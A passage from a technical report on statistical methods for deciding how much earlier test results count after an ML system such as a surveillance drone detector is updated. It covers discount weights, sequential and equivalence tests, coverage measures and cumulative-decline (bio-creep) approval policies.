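D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the old and new outcomes are. If the old success rate is p₀ and the new one is p, then

D = p₀ ln(p₀/p) + (1 − p₀) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)).

For the drone, with 200 old tests and an old success rate of 0.95, the formula gives these values:

| True rate after the update | D | Best weight | What the 200 old tests are worth |
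|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 200 new tests |
| 0.94 | 0.0009 | 0.73 | 145 new tests |
| 0.90 | 0.017 | 0.13 | 26 new tests |
| 0.75 | 0.144 | 0.017 | 3.4 new tests |

More old testing cannot make up for a large change. The old results are never worth more than 1 ÷ (2D) new tests, no matter how many times the testers flew the old version. If the rate fell to 0.75, that limit is 3.5 new tests.

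Testers need the new success rate to calculate D, but that rate is what they are trying to find out. After 15 successes in 20 missions, the 95 per cent credible interval for the new rate runs from 0.53 to 0.89. Across that range, the 200 old tests are worth anything from 1 to 20 new ones.

Moderate errors in w do little harm. Reznik calculates that doubling the best weight adds only about 0.15 to the total log-loss, and concludes that testers only need to know D to within an order of magnitude. Ignoring a large change does much more harm. In one of the paper's exact calculations, the success rate was 30 per cent in 1,000 old trials and 50 per cent in 4,096 new ones. The excess log-loss was 3.2 with the best weight and 67.4 with full pooling. By the standard approximation, it would have been about 3.9 with no old data, so even the best weight reduced it by only about 0.7.

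Teams sometimes keep only their most recent results. If 200 old tests all come from the same version, keeping them all at a weight of 0.1 is better than keeping 20 at full weight. Both options count as 20 tests, but chance affects the success rate less in 200 tests than in 20.

### Learning from earlier updates

Testers can estimate how much an update usually changes the success rate by fitting a hierarchical model that treats each earlier version as a group. If the versions' success rates differ a lot, old results should count for less. *ANPP* (2024), a paper on borrowing data from several earlier clinical trials, builds on a known relationship between the discount weight and the variance in such a model.

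For success rates, the relationship is roughly

w = 1 ÷ (1 + ns² ÷ [p(1 − p)]),

where s is the typical difference in success rate between one version and the next. Reznik's formula reduces to nearly the same expression when the change is small. With 200 old tests and a success rate near 0.95, a typical difference of 2 percentage points gives a weight of 0.37, so the old tests are worth about 75 new ones. With a typical difference of 5 points they are worth 17, and with 10 points they are worth 5.

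A programme with only a few past updates cannot estimate s well. Suppose five updates suggest a typical difference of 5 points. Even if the testers had measured each difference exactly, s could plausibly be between 3 and 12 points. The old tests could therefore be worth as many as 39 new ones or as few as 3.

With several old versions, testers can also give each its own weight. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026), a review of clinical methods, describes a model in which these weights come from a common distribution, so the analysis can discount one unusual data set more than the others. A basic hierarchical model ignores the order of the versions, although last month's drone is usually a better guide than the first prototype. It also assumes that the latest update is like the earlier ones. If developers who have always added a few photographs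 and retrained now replace the whole network, the small differences between past versions will make them far too confident in the old results.

### Letting the new results choose the weight

Testers can estimate w together with the success rate instead of fixing w. Statisticians call this the normalized power prior. The estimate of w is meant to be high if the old and new results agree and low if they conflict.

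Testers can learn little about w from 20 new tests. If the drone's testers start by treating all weights between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the average weight after 15 successes in 20 is still about 0.26, and the estimated success rate is 0.85. If the updated drone had succeeded in 19 missions out of 20, in perfect agreement with the old record, the average weight would have risen only from 0.50 to 0.54.

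Pawel, Aust and Held (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, showed for binomial and normal data that as samples grow, the estimated weight on the old data goes to 0 if the data sets conflict but does not go to 1 if they agree. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved a similar result for a broad class of regression models. Reznik argues that the weight should go to 0 when the data sets conflict, since the best weight for a very large conflicting data set is close to 0, and that evidence is wasted only when the data sets agree and the weight does not go to 1.

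Another method reacts faster. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a review of borrowing methods, describes priors that mix two possibilities: the old data apply, or they are irrelevant. In a simplified version for the drone, the testers give each possibility a probability of 50 per cent. The new results are about ten times as likely if the old data are irrelevant than if they apply, so the probability that they apply falls to 9 per cent and the estimated success rate is 0.75.

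The table compares the estimates for a poor and a good set of new results.

| Treatment of the old results | Estimate after 15 of 20 | Estimate after 19 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Estimated weight | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Mixture, starting at one half | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| No weight | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The mixture suits updates that usually leave performance unchanged but occasionally break something. Its estimate still depends on the starting probability. Testers who began 90 per cent sure that the old record applied would get 0.82 after 15 successes in 20. The mixture also fits poorly when an update makes the drone slightly worse, because neither of its two possibilities is then true.

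### Gradual drift and sudden change

Retraining happens on a known date, but operating conditions can change without anyone noticing. If the change is gradual, testers can use steady forgetting, in which every result loses a fixed share of its weight each week. Suppose they fly ten missions a week and multiply all earlier weights by 0.8 each week. The total weight then levels off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 missions.

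Forgetting handles slow drift well because the most recent results always count most, but it responds slowly to a sudden change. If the success rate drops overnight from 0.95 to 0.75, the weighted average will be about 0.91 after one week, 0.82 after five and 0.77 after ten. When nothing changes, forgetting discards useful evidence, because the testers never have more than 50 missions' worth, however long they fly.

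Reznik found that after a single known update, if the new success rate is stable, giving the old version's results a constant weight works at least as well as reducing that weight further as new results arrive. The old results lose influence anyway as the new ones outnumber them. Gradually reducing the weight of older results becomes useful if the current version's success rate drifts.

Testers can use change-point detection to find sudden changes that happen at an unknown time. A common method, cumulative sum (CUSUM), keeps a running score. To look for a drop in the success rate from 0.95 to 0.75, testers add ln(0.25/0.05) = 1.61 for each failure and ln(0.75/0.95) = −0.24 for each success, and reset the score to 0 whenever it becomes negative. Successes offset occasional failures, but a cluster of failures raises the score. If testers raise an alarm when the score reaches 6.9, they will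 get a false alarm at most about once per 1,000 missions on average.

With that threshold, they would detect the drop to 0.75 after roughly 30 missions. Detecting a drop to 0.90 would take more than 300, even with a score designed for it, because the old and new rates produce such similar results. After an alarm, the testers estimate when the change happened and discard or discount everything earlier, so they lose good evidence if the alarm was false. When a small drop goes undetected, they keep pooling results from before and after it as if nothing had changed. The method works poorly for slow drift, which has no single moment of change to find.

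### Is the new version at least as good?

Developers release an update because they think it is an improvement. Testers can use that belief without assuming anything about the size of the change. After 190 successes in 200 missions, starting from a uniform prior, they can be 99 per cent sure that the old version's success rate exceeded 0.90. If they are also 90 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, they can be at least

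0.99 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.89

sure that the new version's rate exceeds 0.90. This holds however the two beliefs depend on each other. As in conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and accepts the least favourable conclusion they allow.

The argument suits small corrections to a system with a long record, and it lets testers judge the new version before it has flown. However, it gives no credit for improvement, and the 90 per cent figure needs evidence. A developer whose last 20 updates included two that made the drone worse could defend a figure near 90 per cent, but a developer releasing a first update would have no earlier updates to base it on.

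If the belief is wrong, the conclusion is wrong by about as much, so the testers still need to check the belief against new results. Fifteen successes in 20 missions are about six times as likely at a success rate of 0.75 as at 0.90. If those were the only two possible rates, this result would lower the testers' confidence from 89 per cent to 57. A system that is "no worse" on average can also be worse in cases that matter, for example if the new detector finds more trucks but misses more motorcycles.

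### Transfer distance and transfer roughness

All these methods need new mission results, or at least a history of updates. Testers would like to measure the change itself and use that to calculate how much to discount old results, especially when labelled results are scarce but unlabelled images are plentiful.

In *A Systems Theory of Transfer Learning*, Cody and Beling distinguish two obstacles to carrying knowledge from one learning system to another. Transfer distance measures the difference between the probability distributions of the two systems' inputs, outputs or both. They expect it to be larger from desert to jungle than from desert to tundra, because a drone in the jungle sees far more foliage. Transfer roughness describes what is lost because the systems have different structures. It can be greater in one direction than the other, as with the aircraft that has radar and the one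 that doesn't, and it is zero between isomorphic systems. Because structural differences have no general scale, testers can use roughness as a warning that old results don't carry over, but not to calculate how much weight to give those results.

Distance does come with numbers. Cody and Beling summarize several theorems in the rough form

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + transfer distance + a constant,

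where the constant depends on things like the amount of data and the complexity of the model. This limits how bad the error could be, and the actual error may be much smaller.

Cody, Adams and Beling (2021), in *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation*, tried the idea on three problems. The first involved a hydraulic actuator, a machine that turns fluid pressure into motion. A classifier could tell with 98 per cent accuracy, from sensor readings, whether the actuator was healthy or damaged. After engineers took the actuator apart and rebuilt it, the classifier did little better than guessing.

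The researchers measured the change with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For distributions with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, it is

H = √[½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²].

The distance between readings before and after the rebuild was 0.22 for the healthy machine and 0.54 for the damaged one. Operators in the field mostly collect readings from healthy machines, so they would measure the smaller distance and underestimate the change. The estimates also needed at least 300 to 350 readings from the rebuilt machine to stabilize.

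In the second problem, the researchers trained a classifier on handwritten digits and tested it on the same digits rotated 90 degrees. It tended to do worse on the digits whose distributions had moved furthest. It recognized 0 most often, probably because a 0 looks much the same after a rotation.

The third problem is the most similar to the drone case. A neural network learned to detect aircraft in about 20,000 overhead images of Southern California and was then tested on about 12,000 images of Northern California. Its accuracy fell from nearly 98 per cent to nearly 85. The average divergence was 5.60 between two batches of Southern images and 5.97 between Southern and Northern batches. The error rate therefore rose about sevenfold when the divergence rose by only 7 per cent. Cody and colleagues call the divergence a sign of a "slight drop" in performance, but they also say that an error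 rate of 15 per cent instead of 2 could amount to failure in defence.

The distance was more informative for individual groups of images. Aircraft that the network missed in Northern California had a divergence of 1.99 from the Southern aircraft, compared with 0.94 for those it found. But the researchers needed correct labels to separate the two groups, and testers who have labels can measure accuracy directly.

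### Can a measured distance set the weight?

Testers without labels can only measure the distance between inputs, which is not a reliable substitute for D in Reznik's formula. D compares outcomes, and the distance between inputs can be larger or smaller than D.

In the earlier example, the share of daylight traffic falls from 90 to 50 per cent and the drone's detection rate falls from 91.5 to 77.5 per cent. The Hellinger distance between the two traffic mixes is 0.32. If the drone detected vehicles as well at dusk as by day, its detection rate would not change, but the distance would still be 0.32. If the developers retrain the detector while the traffic stays the same, the distance is 0 even if retraining makes the detector much worse.

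When only the inputs change, the divergence between inputs is at least as large as the divergence between outcomes, so basing the weight of old tests on the input divergence is cautious. In the traffic example, 200 old tests would count as 1.3 new ones instead of 7. Errors in estimating the divergence can make this weight useless. Cody and colleagues found a divergence of 5.60 between batches from the same region, which would make 200 old tests count as less than a tenth of one new test, even though nothing had changed.

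Discounting is also the wrong remedy if the testers know what changed. If only the traffic mix has shifted, every old result is still valid for its own time of day, and the testers can recalculate the average with the new mix. Chen and colleagues describe a related method that groups old and new cases by their recorded characteristics and gives each group a weight based on how much the two data sets overlap. They warn that the method cannot detect a change in outcomes among cases with the same recorded characteristics. Such a change could occur in medicine if doctors became better at giving the standard treatment, or with the drone if its lens got scratched or its detector was replaced with a new version.

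In *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Kimura and Tamano (2026) have the analyst assume a maximum distance between the old and new data instead of measuring it. This maximum limits how far the average outcomes can differ. The method subtracts the largest bias possible within that limit before testing for success, and chooses the weight on the old data that gives the best chance of detecting a real effect. With a weight of 0.1, the drone's 200 old missions count as 20 and make up half of the combined data. If the old rate could be wrong by up to 20 percentage points, the combined estimate could be wrong by up to 10, or up to 18 at full weight. Kimura and Tamano note that protection against every possible mismatch requires a weight of 0.

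To turn a measured distance into a weight, testers would need a record of many past changes, each with a distance measured beforehand and a change in success rate measured afterwards. Building that record would take a lot of testing. Even with 200 missions before a change and 200 after it, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference would be about 6 percentage points if the success rate is near 0.90. The record would also have to cover the same kinds of change as the next one, since a curve fitted to changes of scenery doesn't show how retraining affects the success rate. The experiments by Cody and colleagues make it plausible that larger distances go with larger losses, but they are far from providing such a curve.

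### Updating assurance during operation

Testers can also put off part of the judgement until the system is in use and update their confidence as it runs. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, built an early version of this approach for an uncrewed aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and whether it is pointing the right way, and a conventional controller steers.

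The researchers added a monitor that calculates the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. The monitor is a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that links the quantities at each moment to those at the next. It combines the camera image, the neural network's estimates and a check for unusual images, and forecasts the aircraft's position about two seconds ahead. If the probability that the aircraft is outside the limit is at least 30 per cent, the monitor treats the safety claim as false. The system can then slow or stop the aircraft.

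They built the monitor with about 37,000 images from a flight simulator and tested it in light and weather that were new to both the monitor and the neural network. The table shows some of the results.

| Neural network's training, and test conditions | Safe positions recognized, network alone | Violations recognized, network alone | Safe positions recognized, monitor | Violations recognized, monitor |
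|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon images; clear, 7:30 am | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear morning and clear afternoon images; clear, 11:45 am | 100% | 20% | 98% | 80% |
| Clear morning and clear afternoon images; overcast, 12:15 pm | 100% | 1% | 80% | 99% |

In the last row, the neural network almost always estimated that the aircraft was within the limit, even when it was outside. The monitor detected nearly all the violations but raised a false alarm for one safe position in five. These results come entirely from simulation. The monitor also learned from past data, so it can go out of date like the system it monitors.

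The monitor has a narrower purpose than the discount weight. It checks whether the aircraft is safe at this moment, and does not revise the estimated success rate of the whole system. Asaadi and colleagues did not use such measurements to update the wider safety argument, which they left for future work. They suggested that people should revise the written argument between missions, while the aircraft responds to the numbers during them.

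Cody later proposed connecting such measurements across a whole system. The slides *Enabling SE for AI with Test and Evaluation Harnesses for Learning Systems* describe a test harness that uses information about the learned component, the equipment around it and the environment to produce evaluations throughout the system's life. According to the slides, accuracy on held-out data can show whether a learning algorithm works as intended, but not whether a particular model will perform well where it is used. Cody leaves the standard design of such a harness to further studies.

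### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

Continuous monitoring can raise the false-alarm rate of a classical test. A test designed for a 5 per cent rate achieves it only if the testers look at the results once, at a time fixed in advance. If they look ten times at regular intervals and stop at the first significant result, the rate is about 19 per cent, and it keeps growing with further looks.

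A Bayesian posterior does not depend on how often testers check it, but it also does not limit the rate of false positives. If testers keep checking and approve a drone as soon as the posterior probability of meeting the requirement passes 95 per cent, they can approve a drone just below the requirement far more than 5 per cent of the time.

The main non-Bayesian alternative is a sequential test that is valid at any time. One way to understand it is as a bet against the claim that the drone succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time. The testers start with 1 unit of imaginary money. To bet that the true rate is 0.75, they multiply their money by 0.75/0.90 = 0.83 after each success and by 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 after each failure. If the true rate is 0.90, the expected multiplier is

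0.90 × 0.83 + 0.10 × 2.5 = 1,

so the bet is fair, and if the rate is higher, the testers lose money on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality says that someone who starts with 1 unit and makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The testers can therefore check after every mission and reject the claim as soon as they have 20 units, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent over the whole life of the test.

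After 15 successes and 5 failures, the testers have 6.3 units, which is not enough to reject a success rate of 0.90. A similar bet against a rate of 0.95 would have grown to 90 units, so they can conclude that the updated system's success rate is below 0.95, but not yet that it is below 0.90. If the true rate is 0.75, they will need about 32 missions on average to reject 0.90.

This guarantee requires no prior or discount weight. Missions need not be independent or have a constant success rate, as long as the chance of success on each mission, given everything that happened before, is at least 0.90 when the claim is true. The old results can still help the testers choose their bet. A bad choice cannot raise the false-alarm rate, but it can make the test useless. If testers bet on 0.75 when the true rate is 0.88, their money will most likely dwindle, and they will probably never detect the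 shortfall. Spreading the money over several possible rates reduces this risk but slows the test.

The test has two other drawbacks. It provides evidence against a claim, but a commander may want the probability that the next mission will succeed, which requires a prior. It also reacts slowly to a late change. If the drone first flies 500 missions at a success rate of 0.95, the testers lose almost all their money, and after a drop to 0.75 they would need about 720 more missions to reach 20 units. Starting a new bet after each known update avoids this. For changes at unknown times, the testers can use CUSUM, which in effect starts a new bet whenever the money falls below 1 unit. They can then limit how often false alarms occur, but no longer the chance of ever having one.

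## When are two tests equivalent?

A discount weight lets testers count an old result as a fraction of a new one. Wach and colleagues aimed more ambitiously for "an understanding of equivalence of testing", with which testers would know when one test can replace another. They describe equivalence in terms of morphisms. Other testers use "equivalence" to mean similar scores, similar conditions or the same conclusion, and two tests can be equivalent in one of these senses but not in the others.

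Every test of the drone involves a version of the drone, a set of conditions and a way of scoring the results. After retraining, testers usually compare two versions in the same conditions. If they want to replace a trial over a guarded field with one over a suburban street, they have to compare the conditions.

### Four definitions

| Two tests are equivalent if... | Question this answers |
|---|---|
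| a morphism connects their systems and their missions | Do the two set-ups work in the same way, so that they should also agree in situations nobody has tried? |
| the success rates differ by no more than an agreed margin | Does the drone do about equally well in both? |
| they include the same combinations of conditions | Did the testers try the same kinds of situation? |
| they lead to the same posterior or the same decision | Does it matter to the commander which test the team ran? |

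Tests connected by a morphism can have different success rates. Suppose two drones have the same design, except that one sends an alert after two successive detections and the other after three. A parameter morphism connects them, since their alert rules have the same form and differ in one number. But if a vehicle appears in three images, and the detector has an independent 0.9 probability of recognizing it in each, the first drone sends an alert 89 per cent of the time and the second 73 per cent. Wach distinguishes equivalence from equality partly for this reason. An "identity isomorphism", which requires the same structure and the same parameter values, would rule out such a difference.

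Equal success rates don't imply a morphism either. The averaging and boundary detectors agreed on every image, but they had different learning algorithms and stopped agreeing after the next update.

Two tests can include the same combinations of conditions and still give different scores, because coverage doesn't measure how often each combination occurs. In the earlier traffic example, the drone's detection rate fell when more of the vehicles passed at dusk, although both mixes of traffic included daylight and dusk. Two tests can also give the same score with no conditions in common. For example, the drone might detect 90 per cent of vehicles on a dry suburban road and 90 per cent on a wet mountain road.

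Whether two tests lead to the same decision depends on how the commander decides. In the earlier example, the probability that the drone met its requirement was 0.82 after 18 successes in 20 missions and more than 0.999 after 180 in 200. A commander who requires a probability of 0.80 would accept the drone after either test, but one who requires 0.95 would accept it only after the longer test.

Two tests can lead to the same posterior and still differ under classical statistics. Suppose one team plans 20 missions and gets 18 successes, while another plans to stop at its second failure, which comes on the 20th mission. Both teams end up with the posterior Beta(19, 3). To show by classical methods that the success rate exceeds 0.75, each team would calculate the probability of a result at least this good if the rate were exactly 0.75. That probability is 9 per cent for the first team and 3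 per cent for the second, so only the second team's result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

That comparison works only once the results are known. Testers still choosing between two tests need a stricter version of the fourth definition, in which both tests have the same chance of leading to each possible posterior.

### Comparing the conditions

Software testers have found that interactions between a few parameters cause most failures, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains, so they try to include every combination of two or three settings instead of every combination of all settings. They can then compare test conditions by combinatorial coverage, which is the share of these smaller combinations that a test includes.

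Suppose the drone's testers record three conditions with two values each: day or dusk, dry or rain, and car or truck. These values form eight full combinations and 12 pairs, such as "dusk and rain" or "rain and truck". The table shows two tests of four flights each.

| Flight | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day, dry, car | Day, dry, car |
| 2 | Day, rain, truck | Day, dry, truck |
| 3 | Dusk, dry, truck | Day, rain, car |
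| 4 | Dusk, rain, car | Dusk, dry, car |

Test A includes all 12 pairs. Test B, which changes one condition at a time, includes only nine. It never combines dusk with rain, dusk with a truck, or rain with a truck.

To compare data sets directly, Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and Kacker proposed set-difference coverage in 2021. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it for a data set T compared with a data set S as

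number of combinations in T but not in S ÷ number of combinations in T.

It is 0 if S contains everything in T, and 1 if they have nothing in common. Comparing test A with test B gives 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25, while comparing B with A gives 0. Test A could therefore replace test B for coverage, but B could not replace A. Testers can calculate this without access to the model, which helps when a supplier keeps the model secret.

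Cody and colleagues tried the measure on handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: which digit it was, whether it had a closed loop, how much ink it contained, and which of 25 regions it fell into when an autoencoder (another neural network) summarized its appearance. An image counted as covered if every pair of its factor values also appeared together in at least one of the upright digits.

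| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright compared with rotated | Rotated compared with upright | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 0.15 | 0.07 | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 17% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 21% | 9% |

The network did much worse on uncovered images at every angle, so the measure can help testers find hard cases. It works less well as a definition of equivalent tests, because accuracy on covered images also fell, from 96 to 21 per cent. The share of combinations in the upright images that were missing from the rotated images rose as accuracy fell. But testers would more naturally look for combinations in the new data that were missing from the training data, and that share stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 as the network's accuracy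 fell from nearly perfect to very low.

The result also depended on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the autoencoder region, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because rotation hardly changes the other three factors. If the drone's testers record light and weather but not dirt on the lens, two otherwise identical tests, one with a clean lens and one with a dirty lens, will have the same coverage. Cody and colleagues present their experiment as a rebuttal of Li and colleagues, who had found no correlation between coverage and error inside neural networks. The experiment shows that coverage can correlate with error when the factors are well chosen, but *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes that the usefulness of coverage depends heavily on the data set.

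Cody and colleagues also trained two networks whose results show that systems can score the same on one familiar test and still perform differently on others. One network learned only from digits rotated by 15 degrees, and the other from digits rotated by 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Both scored 99 per cent on new digits rotated by 15 degrees. On digits rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the first got about 73 per cent right and the second about 85. The second network had the advantage of more training images (12,000 instead of 9,000) and had already seen digits rotated by 30 degrees.

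### Why finding no difference is not enough

Testers most often compare success rates, and they often do it badly. Suppose the old drone succeeds in 19 of 20 missions and the updated one in 16 of 20. A standard significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions are equally good. Here it is 0.34, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the testers find "no significant difference".

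Twenty missions per version are too few to tell whether the versions are equivalent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs roughly from 37 points worse to 7 points better, so the update may have made the system much worse.

A significance test assumes that the versions are equal and requires strong evidence to conclude otherwise. A developer who wants an update to pass therefore has a reason to run fewer trials. Large tests, on the other hand, can find statistically significant differences that the commander may not care about, such as success rates of 95.0 and 94.7 per cent when each version flies 100,000 missions.

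### Equivalence margins

Testers can avoid both problems by reversing the burden of proof. Before the test, they choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference in performance they will treat as practically unimportant. They then assume the difference is larger than the margin until the data show otherwise.

With a margin of 2 percentage points, testers using the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) declare two versions equivalent if they can reject both the claim that the new version is at least 2 points worse and the claim that it is at least 2 points better, each at the 5 per cent level. This happens exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2 points. Drug regulators use the same procedure to check that the body absorbs a generic medicine much as it absorbs the original.

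A non-inferiority test uses only the first half of the procedure. It checks that the new version is not worse by more than the margin, and sets no limit on how much better it can be. This is usually the right test for an update, because an improvement in the drone is acceptable. A surrogate needs both halves, because a simulation that overstates the drone's success rate by 5 points is as misleading as one that understates it by 5 points.

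The Bayesian version calculates the posterior probability that the difference lies inside the margin. In the table, the old drone succeeded in 1,425 missions out of 1,500, or 95 per cent, and each row shows a possible result for the new version in another 1,500 missions. The probabilities assume separate uniform priors for the two success rates.

| New version's successes | Difference in points | 90% confidence interval | Probability that it is less than 2 points worse | Probability that it is within 2 points either way |
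|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,455 | +2.0 | +0.8 to +3.2 | More than 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 1,419 | −0.4 | −1.7 to +0.9 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 1,407 | −1.2 | −2.6 to +0.2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The version with 1,455 successes is non-inferior but not equivalent, and the one with 1,419 is both. The version with 1,407 is neither, although an ordinary test would show no statistically significant difference between it and the old drone.

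Testers need to choose the prior carefully. Two separate uniform priors give only a 4 per cent probability, before any testing, that the success rates lie within 2 points of each other, which is too pessimistic for most updates. But suppose testers assume that updates typically change the rate by about 1 point in either direction. A normal prior on the difference, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, already gives a 95 per cent probability that the difference is inside the margin, so they could approve the update without flying any missions.

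Choosing the margin is a judgement about the mission that statistics can't settle. A margin of two points allows the drone's success rate to fall from 95 to 93 per cent, which raises failures from five to seven in every 100 missions, an increase of 40 per cent. If the success rate started at 99 per cent, the same margin would let failures triple, from one to three in every 100 missions.

### How many trials does a margin require?

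For a non-inferiority test, the number of trials per version is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates of the two versions, and d is the distance between their true difference and the edge of the margin. The number 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent error rate, and 0.842 comes from the power, which is 80 per cent in this example. Power is the chance that a version that deserves to pass will pass.

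If both versions really succeed 95 per cent of the time and the margin is 2 points, then

n = 6.18 × 0.095 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,470.

To show non-inferiority, the testers need about 1,470 independent trials of each version, or 2,940 in total. To show equivalence in both directions, they would need about 2,030 of each. Halving the margin to 1 point would raise the non-inferiority requirement to nearly 5,900 trials per version, while a margin of 5 points would lower it to about 235.

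These figures assume that the new version is exactly as good as the old one. If it is really 1 point better, 590 trials of each version are enough. If it is 1 point worse, which the margin allows, the testers need about 6,400 trials of each to have the same chance of approving it. Developers who expect an update to reduce performance slightly therefore need a much longer test.

Testers can often do better by running both versions on the same inputs. If they play the same video clips to the old and new detectors, a dark clip that defeats both of them reveals nothing about the difference between them. Only the clips on which the two versions disagree matter. For two equally good versions, the formula becomes

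n = 6.18 × share of clips on which they disagree ÷ d².

Two versions that each fail on 5 per cent of clips, independently of each other, disagree on 9.5 per cent, so the testers again need 1,470 clips. A retrained detector usually fails on many of the same clips as its predecessor. If the two disagree on 4 per cent of clips, the testers need about 620, and each version still processes every clip. Even in the worst case, when the versions never fail on the same clip, they disagree on 10 per cent and pairing raises the number needed only to about 1,550.

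Pairing is easy with stored video but harder in the field, because two drones can't fly in exactly the same place. Flying them side by side above the same street, as Wach and colleagues did, comes close. Testers also need new clips for each update. If they use the same 620 every time, developers will gradually fit their detectors to those clips, even unintentionally.

### How small losses add up

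Suppose the developers update the drone ten times, and the testers allow each version's success rate to be up to 2 percentage points lower than the one before. If every update loses the full 2 points, each version is within the rule, but the success rate falls from 95 to 75 per cent and the drone fails five times as often as it did at the start.

This can happen because differences within the margin can add up across comparisons. If version A is within 2 points of version B, and B is within 2 points of C, A and C may be up to 4 points apart. With exact morphisms or identical coverage, if A matches B and B matches C, then A also matches C.

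Sampling error slows the decline, because testers need convincing evidence before they approve an update. With 1,470 trials per version, an update that is 2 points worse has a 5 per cent chance of passing. An update that is half a point worse has about a 57 per cent chance at first, and ten such updates would bring the drone down to 90 per cent. More testing does not solve the problem. With 100,000 trials per version, an update that is 1.5 points worse would almost certainly pass, since the testers could be sure it was inside the margin.

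Statisticians who work on drug trials call this decline bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it for software that decides whether a patient has a disease. They scored the software on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it recognizes, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy. An update was acceptable if neither score fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one improved.

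In one simulation, the developer kept proposing slightly worse versions over 200 time steps. Each was 2.5 points worse than the approved version on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the score that fell alternated between proposals. Every proposal was acceptable compared with the approved version, but accepting two in a row lowered both scores by 1.25 points. The first step had 200 patients available for testing, and each later step had ten more than the one before.

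In another simulation, with 100 steps and 200 new patients per step, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. The table shows the average sensitivity of the last approved version. The specificity results were nearly the same.

| Approval policy | Steady decline | Alternating improvement and decline |
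|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Under steady decline, testers who compared each proposal with the latest version approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by 7 points. When testers used the original version for comparison, they approved only about one update, and sensitivity fell by less than 1 point. A fixed baseline is therefore effective against cumulative decline. For the drone, every version would have to be within 2 points of the originally certified 95 per cent, however many updates came in between.

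The other simulation shows the weakness of a fixed baseline. Once the software had improved well beyond the original, almost any update could pass, so the testers approved about 42 updates and lost much of the improvement. Comparing each proposed update with every previously approved version prevented both kinds of loss.

That policy also limited the total number of bad approvals testers could expect. In ten independent tests, each with a 5 per cent error rate, the chance of approving at least one unacceptable version can be as high as 40 per cent. Feng and colleagues limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any period of about 15 steps, which gives each test an error rate of about 1.3 per cent if testers spread it evenly over 15 proposals.

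A strict approval policy delays good updates. In a simulation where the developer retrained the software on more and more data, specificity averaged 93 per cent over the run under a policy of approving every proposal, and 86 per cent under the strict policy. Both policies ended at about 95 per cent. Feng and colleagues conclude that automatic rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

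Nearly all these simulations assume that the patient population stays the same. When Feng and colleagues let conditions change so much that the better version at one time was the worse at another, the strict policy averaged 69 per cent, slightly worse than the 71 per cent for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this case and notes that the earlier error guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

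Changing conditions are a reason to keep the drone's original software as well as its score. If the army moves the drone to a foggier region, the 95 per cent it scored at certification is no longer a fair standard. But testers can still measure whether the updates have made the drone worse by running the original and new versions on the same foggy clips. A separate minimum success rate would protect against both versions being inadequate in fog.

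### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has turned some of these ideas into a working procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with a new device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again each time. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. The idea is spreading to other countries. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalized a document on how agencies can adopt such plans.

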